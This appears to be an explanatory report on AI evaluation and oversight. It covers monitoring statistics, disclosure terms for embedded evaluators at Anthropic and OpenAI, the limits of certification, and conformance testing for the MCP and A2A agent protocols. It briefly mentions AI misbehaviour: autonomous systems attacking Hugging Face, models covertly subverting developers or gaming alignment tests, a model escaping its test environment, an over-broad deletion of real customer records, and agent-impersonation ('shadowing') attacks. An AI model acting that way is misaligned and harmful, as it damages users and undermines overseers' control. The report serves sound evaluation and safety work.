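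The evaluator could not claim that the agent is safe, or that it would do as well in another shop. Even a forecast for next month assumes that customers will make similar requests. A 95 percent success rate may be good or bad, depending on the comparison. Singapore AISI suggests comparing a system with its earlier version, with people doing the same work, or with similar systems. If the shop's staff handle 99 percent of requests correctly, the agent makes mistakes five times as often as they do.

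Monitoring after release can fill gaps left by the test, mainly by covering many more cases. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one out of 1,000 conversations. A test of 300 conversations has a 74 percent chance of missing it. In a service with 10,000 conversations a day, the mistake will happen about ten times a day. If reviewers read 200 randomly chosen conversations a day, they have about an 18 percent chance of seeing the mistake on the first day and about a 75 percent chance within a week.

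The random choice matters because complaints give a distorted picture. A customer who doesn't get a refund will probably complain, but one who gets a refund by mistake probably won't. Complaints are still useful for finding faults that no reviewer thought to look for.

Monitoring can also reveal changes outside the model, such as new habits among users. Singapore AISI recommends using pre-release tests to decide which later results should trigger a closer look. The shop might suspend automatic refunds if reviewers find two wrong ones in a week.

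Outside evaluators may have trouble getting the records, since real conversations contain private information. D'Amore and colleagues proposed solving this problem for hospitals by running checking software inside the hospital's own network to measure document quality. An AI evaluator could similarly give a company a scoring program and receive only the counts. The evaluator would first have to test the program on conversations with known faults, and someone with permission to read a random sample of the real conversations would have to check the program's results on them.

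Some failures are too serious to leave to monitoring. A shop can recover from a few wrong refunds, but if a model gives one user real help with a biological weapon, a record of the conversation comes too late. Evaluators have to look for such failures before release, using testers who are more determined than ordinary users and make more attempts.

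## Who judges, what is published, and when a test becomes a certificate

A pass helps customers only if they can find out about it. Plugtest organisers keep each company's results secret, connectathon organisers publish the successes, and browser makers publish all results.

### Three rules of disclosure

ETSI requires every party to sign a confidentiality agreement before it admits anyone to a plugtest. An engineer can then bring a half-finished product and show a competitor where it breaks, without worrying that the competitor's sales staff will tell customers. Afterwards, ETSI reports only anonymous statistics, so buyers learn almost nothing about any one product. If 32 of an event's 400 tests failed, the report would show a 92 percent success rate, even if a single product took part in 40 tests and was involved in all 32 failures.

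IHE publishes its list of passes after several days of review. The list omits failures, so a company can try a difficult new profile without risking public embarrassment, which helps attendance. But a company that entered 15 profiles and passed five looks the same in the list as one that entered five and passed them all. If a company is missing from the list for a profile, it may have failed, withdrawn or never entered. Companies also test the optional parts of a profile, but IHE-Europe leaves out those results, so a hospital that needs one of those options has to ask the company.

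The public dashboard for the shared browser tests shows which tests each browser fails. Web developers can look up a feature before using it, and a browser maker whose product is the only one to fail a test has a strong reason to fix it. Browser makers cannot opt out, because anyone can download a browser and run the tests. ETSI and IHE, by contrast, need companies to attend their events, which gives the companies a say in what is published.

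AI evaluators can test a released model much as they would test a browser, and publish every failure without asking the developer. But to examine an unreleased model, or how a company trains and monitors its models, they need the developer's permission, and the developer can attach conditions.

### Who judges and who pays

The monitors at a connectathon are volunteers from professional societies and health care providers. They apply some months ahead and must have no ties to any participating company. The organisers train them and contribute to their travel costs. Companies pay a fee for each system they register, and some of that money probably reaches the monitors. But no company hires its own monitor, and the fee is the same whether the system passes or fails.

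AI evaluators have also sometimes worked without payment from the companies they assess. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for an assessment in autumn 2026, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

Access is harder to make independent. A monitor who annoys one of the 48 companies at a connectathon can come back next year, because IHE issues the invitation, but METR's staff can work inside Anthropic only for as long as Anthropic lets them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No", because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre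 where some of those employees also work. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team nevertheless uses equipment and a workspace that Anthropic provides. This arrangement is hard to avoid when the evidence is too sensitive to leave the building, but it makes the right to publish more important.

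### What METR could publish about Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic and other AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require redactions.

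In its first large report under this arrangement, METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, holding about 15 interviews and studying internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

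According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, saying that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

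Readers therefore know that something is missing and roughly what it concerns, which is more than a hospital learns from IHE's list. But they cannot check the reasoning. This matters more than usual because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

METR disagreed with its host despite the redactions. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. This is some evidence of independence, but the disagreement was mild, so it doesn't show what would happen after a severe one.

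A committee of British MPs asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company is still assessing. Anthropic could ease this trade-off by letting a second evaluator read the full evidence and state publicly whether it reached the same conclusion. IHE asks for three partners for a similar reason. The secrets would stay inside the company, but it would have to trust a few more people with them.

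### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's earlier rules were stricter. In its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), the company said that outsiders could publish freely about a released model, but that results from testing before release were confidential or needed its approval. It also had the final say over which parts of an assessor's work went into its own safety reports.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations whose staff would work inside the company.

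| Assessor | What it examines | Planned result |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some of them published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally |
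| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | One public report |

The assessors publish their own reports, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI had already included time to fix problems before publication in its principles for outside assessors. A short delay is reasonable if a report describes a weakness that criminals could use. But readers learn less if the delayed report describes only the repaired system, so the assessor should publish the original finding along with the repair.

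Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI pays for computing but does not pay Transluce or its staff. It approves the participants and can screen them for security and conflicts of interest. Transluce will see unedited reasoning from a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about internal-only models. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

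Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. This means someone other than the managers whose work is being assessed will see the full evidence, though the committee belongs to the foundation that oversees the company.

Six people from Apollo Research will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from a report, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can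 disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule about employees protects the company from careless remarks, but it also gives the company some control over testimony from the people most likely to know about a problem. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff ignored a monitoring alert. Apollo can publish this if it finds the alert in the logs, but without access to them it has to ask the company to confirm a damaging story about itself.

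OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the pilot falls far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

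Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, but thinks it breaks Altman's promise. He also observes that Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. That is fair, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience.

### What evaluators should share

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation department (ISED) in a series by the international network of AI institutes, proposes that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default. At a minimum, they would disclose any conflict of interest and much of what the network's July guidance already covers, such as the test's purpose, settings and margin of error.

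The post also advises evaluators not to publish questions about making weapons, methods of getting past a model's safeguards, or enough of a test for developers to train on. They should instead describe how they built and checked the questions, perhaps with some invented examples. Publishing a browser's failures rarely hurts anyone, but publishing prompts that make a model help with an attack would show attackers how to get that help.

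ISED separates three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can see more under controls, and the developer may need every detail to fix the fault. The autumn 2026 arrangements partly follow this pattern but often lack the trusted body. Anthropic would not show its secrets even to a parliamentary committee. Its reason also fits the advice only loosely. The post accepts secrecy that prevents misuse, protects safety or keeps a test valid, but does not list commercial sensitivity. Anthropic could answer that speeding up its rivals would itself be unsafe, but readers cannot judge how much of the redacted material that argument covers.

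### Why a connectathon pass is not a certificate

IHE encourages companies to advertise their results, but it controls the wording. A company may state that it has "completed Connectathon testing" of a particular role in a particular profile. It may not use words such as "certification" or "validation", or compare itself with competitors, and IHE can remove companies that break these rules from the list. IHE's stated reason is that the connectathon is not a certification event and IHE is not a certifying body. The results also do not imply that a company has a product ready for sale.

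ETSI does not certify products at its plugtests either, and its anonymous statistics could not be used to certify them. METR has asked people not to describe its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits. In each case, the organisers want to stop buyers from reading more into a result than the test can support.

A certificate needs several things that these events lack. The certifier has to apply the same fixed tests to every product, but companies at a plugtest choose which tests to run. The certificate has to name a product and version, while IHE names only the company. The certifier also has to keep checking the product after the award and withdraw the certificate if it no longer complies.

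The testing laboratory normally needs accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. An accreditation body visits the laboratory and checks its staff, equipment, methods and impartiality. It then accredits the laboratory for particular kinds of test, so accreditation for testing radios does not cover testing medical software. The standard also requires laboratories to compare their results with those of other laboratories where possible, as the AI institutes did informally in their 2024 pilot.

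In the mid-2010s, IHE set up a conformity assessment scheme of this kind, separate from the connectathon. Under the scheme, accredited laboratories tested specific versions of products.

ISO/IEC 17025 also requires a laboratory to state its decision rule, which describes how the laboratory accounts for uncertainty when it declares a pass. Suppose a certificate requires a shop's refund agent to handle at least 95 percent of requests correctly, and the laboratory tests 300. Under a lenient rule, the agent passes with 285 correct. Under a strict rule, the whole 95 percent confidence interval must lie above the requirement, so the agent needs 293 correct. An agent whose true rate is exactly 95 percent would pass the lenient test slightly more than half the time and the strict one about 2 percent of the time. Two honest laboratories with different rules could therefore disagree about any agent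 that scored between 285 and 292.

Infrequent checks after the award can miss faults for years. If a certifier checks a random tenth of certified products each year, a product that becomes faulty just after its award has a 73 percent chance (0.9 cubed) of escaping detection for three years, even if every check would find the fault. AI evaluators could check hosted models more often, since they can test them at any time without visiting the maker. They would have to vary the questions, because repeating the same test can miss the same problem, as allegedly happened with the 16 drug codes.

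### Proposals for AI, and whether it is ready

Several groups have begun to write the rules that accreditation would need. Transluce will describe the conditions of its pilot using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that other industries have standards for testing and accreditation, and that a later paper will relate them to AI.

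Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or falsify in public reports. Apollo borrows much of this approach from auditing in other high-stakes industries. One claim it will examine at OpenAI is that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use.

Such a claim is much easier to test than "the model is safe", but testing it is still demanding. If Apollo read 3,000 randomly chosen internal sessions and found no attempt, it could be 95 percent confident that attempts occur in fewer than about one session in 1,000. If the company had a million sessions, there could still have been nearly 1,000 attempts, and even that figure assumes that the readers would recognise every attempt they saw. An evaluator could fairly report this result with its limits, but the result would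 not justify a certificate stating that no attempts had occurred.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, borrow the distinction between audit and assurance from accounting. In their terms, an audit looks back at what a system did and where it broke the rules, while assurance also examines how people built it and helps them improve it along the way. Their prototype includes interview questions for everyone involved, from managers to the people the system affects, and a grid for rating each stage of the work against good practice. They tried it on a company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, then interviewed six experts.

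The trials revealed problems specific to each system, which is encouraging. But the researchers accept that two cases and six interviews cannot show that the process improves systems in the long run. Both tools also had a much narrower purpose than a general language model. The researchers describe the training and accreditation of AI auditors as still at an early stage.

The case for moving towards certificates anyway is that buyers have to make decisions before the science of evaluation is perfect. Many organisations that use AI lack the staff to design their own assessment, and Kim and colleagues argue that a standard process would give them consistent expectations and comparable results. Without one, each developer chooses its assessor and negotiates the terms, so customers may be unable to tell a lenient assessor's favourable report from a strict assessor's.

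Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies do not make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine its overseers. It is hard to tell whether a model scored well on an alignment test only because training taught it to game the test. Cotra also argues that safety standards cannot develop while everyone has to rely on judgements they cannot inspect. On that view, the redactions at Anthropic slow down the science that an auditor would need.

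A certificate for the released version of a model would miss some of the worst risks, which arise while the company uses the model internally. Many of these risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Assessment is also slow. METR published its view of Anthropic's July models in November, 16 weeks later, by which time a certificate for those models might have been of little use to anyone choosing a new model.

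Each side is right about a different kind of certificate. Cotra's objection is very strong against a certificate that a general model is safe or under control, but weak against one that a named version of a refund agent met a written requirement on a stated set of requests, with a stated decision rule. Accreditation bodies could start accrediting laboratories even sooner, because they can check whether a laboratory runs a particular test correctly without deciding whether the test measures safety. The laboratory would need enough information to repeat published results. The Frontier Model Forum notes that replication may require a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, which are often hard to get.

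### Private debugging and public assessment

ETSI's secrecy about plugtest results works because nobody treats a plugtest as a verdict on a product. AI developers also need somewhere to show outsiders their failures without having them published right away. Engineers who know that an assessor will publish everything may answer only the questions they are asked.

But if the same team does both jobs, it may judge safeguards it helped design. The developer may also be tempted to decide, after seeing the results, which job the team was doing. Suppose ten assessments produce four unfavourable results, and the developer reclassifies those four as private debugging. The public then sees only the six favourable reports.

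Complete separation also has drawbacks. Few organisations have the skills for either job, and an assessor with the deep access the work requires will also find faults that the developer should fix at once. Withholding those findings just to keep the roles separate would be unreasonable. Transluce's pilot is meant to inform both the company and the public.

A workable rule would be to agree in writing, before the work starts, whether it is a debugging session or an assessment. For a debugging session, the outsiders would publish only when it took place and which versions they examined. For an assessment, they would publish the result whatever it was, and nobody who had advised on a safeguard could help to judge it. The agreement would also need an exception for serious danger. If a team debugging a monitor found that a model had escaped from its test environment, for example, it should be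 free to tell a government institute.

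## Testing how AI agents connect to tools and to each other

Engineers have written detailed specifications for the messages an AI agent sends, though nobody can write down everything the agent should do. An agent that puts a meeting in a calendar has to send a request that the calendar program can process, and the agent and the program often come from different companies. AI developers therefore face the same problem as the two hospitals and have begun to use the same methods.

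### Two protocols for agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to tools and data. The application contains a program called a client, and a program called a server provides access to each tool or data source. The client requests a list of the server's tools, and the server returns the name, description and required inputs of each one. The application gives this list to the language model. For example, if the model calls a search tool to look up otters, the client sends the server the tool's name and the word "otters", then passes the results back to the model.

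Developers usually build on an SDK, a library that writes and reads these messages for them. The main SDKs get nearly half a billion downloads a month, according to the project's announcement of its July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects one agent to another. An agent publishes an "agent card", a file at a fixed web address that lists its skills, where to send messages and how to log in. Another agent reads the card and sends the first agent a task. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines a task as a unit of work with its own identifier and a series of set stages. A travel-planning agent might use A2A to ask a hotel's agent for a room, and MCP to add the booking to the user's calendar.

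A2A began at Google and in August 2026 joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after several open standards for agents (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026). The foundation counts more than 150 organisations as supporters, but Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, found only 5 of 22 AI firms using A2A.

### What the official test suites check

The official conformance suite for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) includes a test tool that acts as a server to test clients and as a client to test servers. One test checks that a client sends the correct name and protocol version when it connects. Others check that the client can call a tool and complete a login. The MCP project also supplies a deliberately broken client that should fail, so that engineers can check the suite itself.

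Tests for the Model Context Protocol long lagged behind its specification. SDK developers worked from the English text, and later tests sometimes revealed that two supposedly compliant SDKs behaved differently. Under new rules, a change to behaviour visible in the protocol's messages cannot become final until someone has added a test for it. A separate file must link every "must" and "should" in the change to a check, or explain why there is none. If a test contradicts the specification, the specification takes precedence and the test counts as a bug.

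The July 2026 version was the first to follow these rules, according to Carleton (2026), who leads the testing work at Anthropic. But the developers of Plain, a web framework, could find the tests for that version only in early "alpha" releases of the suite. The rules also don't apply to older changes, so some long-standing requirements may still have no test. In September, Carleton introduced a hosted service for testing clients and servers already in use.

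The Model Context Protocol project uses the results to rank its SDKs. Its *SDK Tiers* requires a 100 percent pass rate for the top tier and 80 percent for the second, excluding disputed tests. The top tier also requires quick bug fixes and full documentation, which is why the Ruby SDK remained in the second tier despite passing every test. The 80 percent threshold is fairly weak protection for users, because if 15 of 100 tests concerned login, an SDK could fail all of them and still meet the threshold.

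A2A's official test kit reads a product's agent card and chooses tests to match what the card declares, much as ETSI's testers use a maker's support statement. In April 2026 the kit's own description still gave 0.3.0 as the protocol version it tested, although version 1.0 had come out in March.

The two versions show how correct products can fail together. An agent card used to give a single address for messages, but in version 1.0 it gives a list of connections, so an older client that looks for the single address won't find it. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.CR1 Released* describes a workaround in which one card contains both forms. The SDK's developers test the two versions together as well as separately.

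A2A Protocol's *ITK* sends one instruction through a chain of agents built on different SDKs and versions. If the instruction gets through the whole chain, the SDKs can pass messages to each other. The test doesn't require the agents to make sensible decisions.

### Thousands of servers and 65 agent cards

Many published products do not meet these specifications. *Rules Are Not Suggestions* (Dreyer, 2026) analysed 41,924 MCP servers and found that 94 percent failed at least one check. The failure rate was above 80 percent for checking which website a request came from and 22 percent for correctly refusing unauthorised requests. At the time, the official suite did not test for several of the most common faults.

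These figures warrant some caution. Dreyer works for Arcade, which sells MCP hosting and testing, and a server can fail one check and still work for most customers. The specification had also gone through four versions in a year. One requirement with a 67 percent failure rate, a file that specifies where the client should log in, had become mandatory only in the latest version, so a server built for an earlier version could lack the file and still comply with that version.

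Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, checked 20,185 responding web hosts and found agent cards from 65 providers. Only ten cards passed every check, but the checker seems to have been wrong. Lane lists the field "supportedInterfaces" among the faults, while Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Final Released* describes it as part of version 1.0, so some of the cards that failed may be correct. One of the ten cards that passed uses a field intended for older clients, so some of the passing cards may be out of date.

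Lane's simplest finding, which doesn't depend on those checks, is that fifteen providers had put their cards at an address the protocol no longer uses, so a new client would never look there.

### The OpenID Foundation's test of agent security

The OpenID Foundation, which writes widely used login standards, is running an event like a connectathon. The event tests whether MCP products from different makers can work together to control which agents can access a company's systems.

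The OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit Dec 2026 MCP Security Interoperability Event* (2026) sets out five roles, including the client, the MCP server and the authorisation server. The authorisation server decides whether to let a client in and issues it a token, a digital pass to show to the MCP server. Each participant takes at least one role and needs a partner in a complementary one. For example, testing a client's login requires an authorisation server. Access across two organisations requires three products: the client, the login service of the agent's own company, and the other organisation's authorisation server. A successful test with one partner is enough, whereas IHE normally asks for three partners.

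After a test, each participant fills in a table about its partner's product. A tick means a feature worked, a blank means it failed, and "unable to test" means one side doesn't support it. Both sides agree on the results before submitting them, and the foundation rejects contradictory submissions.

In the plan's example, a client called SuperIDE and an authorisation server called MegaIDP fail to complete one type of login. Both leave that login blank, so the foundation accepts the result. But MegaIDP still gets a tick for it in the final table, because it worked with a different client. A customer who wanted to use MegaIDP with SuperIDE would have to check the individual submissions, which the foundation also intends to publish.

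The rule on contradictions can be read in two ways. The main text defines a contradiction as one participant ticking a feature and another leaving the same feature blank. In the three-product example, two participants tick a feature for the authorisation server, while that server's maker leaves it blank for both of their products. The plan allows this because the entries concern different products. That makes sense, but when only two products take part, each has one grader, so on this reading their grades could never contradict each other.

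Participants had until 16 October 2026 to complete at least one successful test. The OpenID Foundation will present the results at a conference in Las Vegas between 7 and 9 December.

Even if every test passed, some security questions would remain open, because the plan consists mostly of exchanges that should succeed. It includes the refusal of a request without a token, but no attempts to gain access with a forged or expired one. The foundation also left a standard for authorising individual tool calls to a possible later event, to keep the first one manageable.

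The US government is also working on agent interoperability. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (February 2026), NIST promised support for industry standards and open-source protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. NIST began by asking for comments on agent security and on how to identify and authorise agents.

### One deletion and three makers

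Suppose a sales team's assistant uses a client, an authorisation server, and an MCP server for the customer database, each from a different maker. An employee asks the assistant to delete the test customer records the team created last week.

The client contacts the database without a token. The database's server refuses the request and directs the client to the authorisation server. The employee logs in there, and the client receives a token, which it sends to the database with the request to delete the records.

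A conformance test can find a fault in one of these messages. For example, if the client asks for its token but leaves out the code that proves it started the login, a test tool acting as the authorisation server will detect the omission. The tester doesn't need the other two products.

Other faults appear only when products are used together. The client may publish a link to its encryption keys, while the authorisation server reads only keys written directly into the client's file. If the specification permits both methods, each product passes its own test and the login still fails. In another case, the authorisation server may issue tokens without a list of permitted actions. The client accepts the token and the database lets it read records, but won't let it delete anything without that list. The login and the search both work, so testers find the problem only if they try a deletion.

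*Debugging the Hardest Parts of MCP with MCP Debugger* (Barbettini, 2026) describes end-to-end login and authorisation failures as by far the biggest category of problems in real use. Many of the products are almost correct, which makes the fault hard to trace.

The most harmful mistake may involve no faulty message. Suppose the team added ten test customers and 40 real ones last week, and the model sends the database a request to delete every customer created that week, not just the test ones. The request has the right form, the token is valid and the employee is allowed to delete customers, so the database removes all 50, and every step would pass a protocol test.

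Akın (2026) similarly notes in *How I Test MCP Tools and MCP Apps* that a model can choose the wrong tool or give it the wrong inputs even when the tool works correctly. The tool's maker may share the blame. Barbettini warns that a model has to guess when a tool's description is vague. "Removes customers" gives the model much less information than a description that includes how to select test records and a warning that deletion is permanent.

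The July version of MCP makes it easier to build a safeguard in which a server replies to a request with a question for the user, then continues once it has the answer. In the project's announcement, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase gives the example of asking the user to confirm a query that would delete data. A conformance test can check that the question and answer are transmitted correctly. But it can't check whether the employee will notice the number 50 on the screen, and MCP's rules allow test writers to leave out requirements about what a client displays, because that can't be observed from the messages.

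An evaluator can test the whole system on a practice database that contains the ten test customers and the 40 real ones. The system would pass only if exactly the ten test customers were gone at the end. The evaluator could then reword the tool's description, or switch off the confirmation, to learn what prevents the mistake. A shared protocol helps because the evaluator can replace one maker's server with another's without rebuilding the test harness.

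### When both sides are agents

With A2A, the product at the other end may also make decisions, and some of the information it needs for them may not reach it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes how Eon, a cloud data company, used the protocol to connect three specialist agents to its assistant. A2A did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough detail about the sources for a second person to check an answer. Without the asker's identity, a specialist agent could give a correctly formatted answer to an employee with no right to see it. Despite these gaps, Eon's engineers would choose A2A again.

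The agent at the other end may also be an impostor. The Agentic AI Foundation describes an attack called shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address. Every message can then follow the protocol and still go to the attacker.

Honest agents can fail together too. Suppose a user asks for a hotel room that they can cancel. The travel-planning agent asks the hotel's agent for "a room for two nights", and the hotel's agent books the cheapest room, which is non-refundable. The hotel's agent did what it was asked to do, so to find the fault, an evaluator has to compare the user's original request with the final booking.

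Testing agents from different developers in pairs could show how often this happens. The evaluator should also pair each agent with a copy of itself. If two agents each fail 5 percent of the time with their own copies but 15 percent of the time with each other, the problem is probably the combination. If one of them also fails 15 percent of the time with its own copy, the evaluator should examine that agent first.

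Such tests quickly become expensive as agents are added. Ten agents make 100 combinations if each plays both roles and is also paired with a copy of itself. The evaluator needs about 140 runs of each combination to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 5 and 15 percent, which makes 14,000 runs for a single task. Testing each of the 90 mixed combinations at the usual 5 percent significance threshold would also produce four or five false alarms on average, even if mixing agents made no difference.

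Interoperability testers struggle to cover every pair even with products simpler than AI agents. At an earlier OpenID event for digital wallets and the programs that check their contents, participants tested 153 of 224 possible pairings, and 90 percent of those succeeded, according to Biometric Update's *mDL, digital wallet spec interoperability demonstrated at OpenID event*. Depending on how the 71 untested pairings would have performed, the success rate for all 224 could have been from about 62 to 93 percent.

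Ordinary software can also give different results from run to run. *Conformance evidence*, an MCP server developer's test record, reports that two tests passed on their own but failed in the full suite. The developer added a short wait for a connection to become ready, then completed ten full runs without a failure. Language models add much more variation, as the repeated runs of LiveMCPBench showed.

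An evaluator could save money by pairing each of the ten agents with its own copy and three of the other nine, chosen at random. That would cut the combinations from 100 to 40 and the runs from 14,000 to 5,600. But if an agent behaves dangerously with only one of the other nine, the evaluator has a one-in-three chance of testing that combination. It would be sensible to add the pairs that customers use most, and any pair that could move money or delete data.
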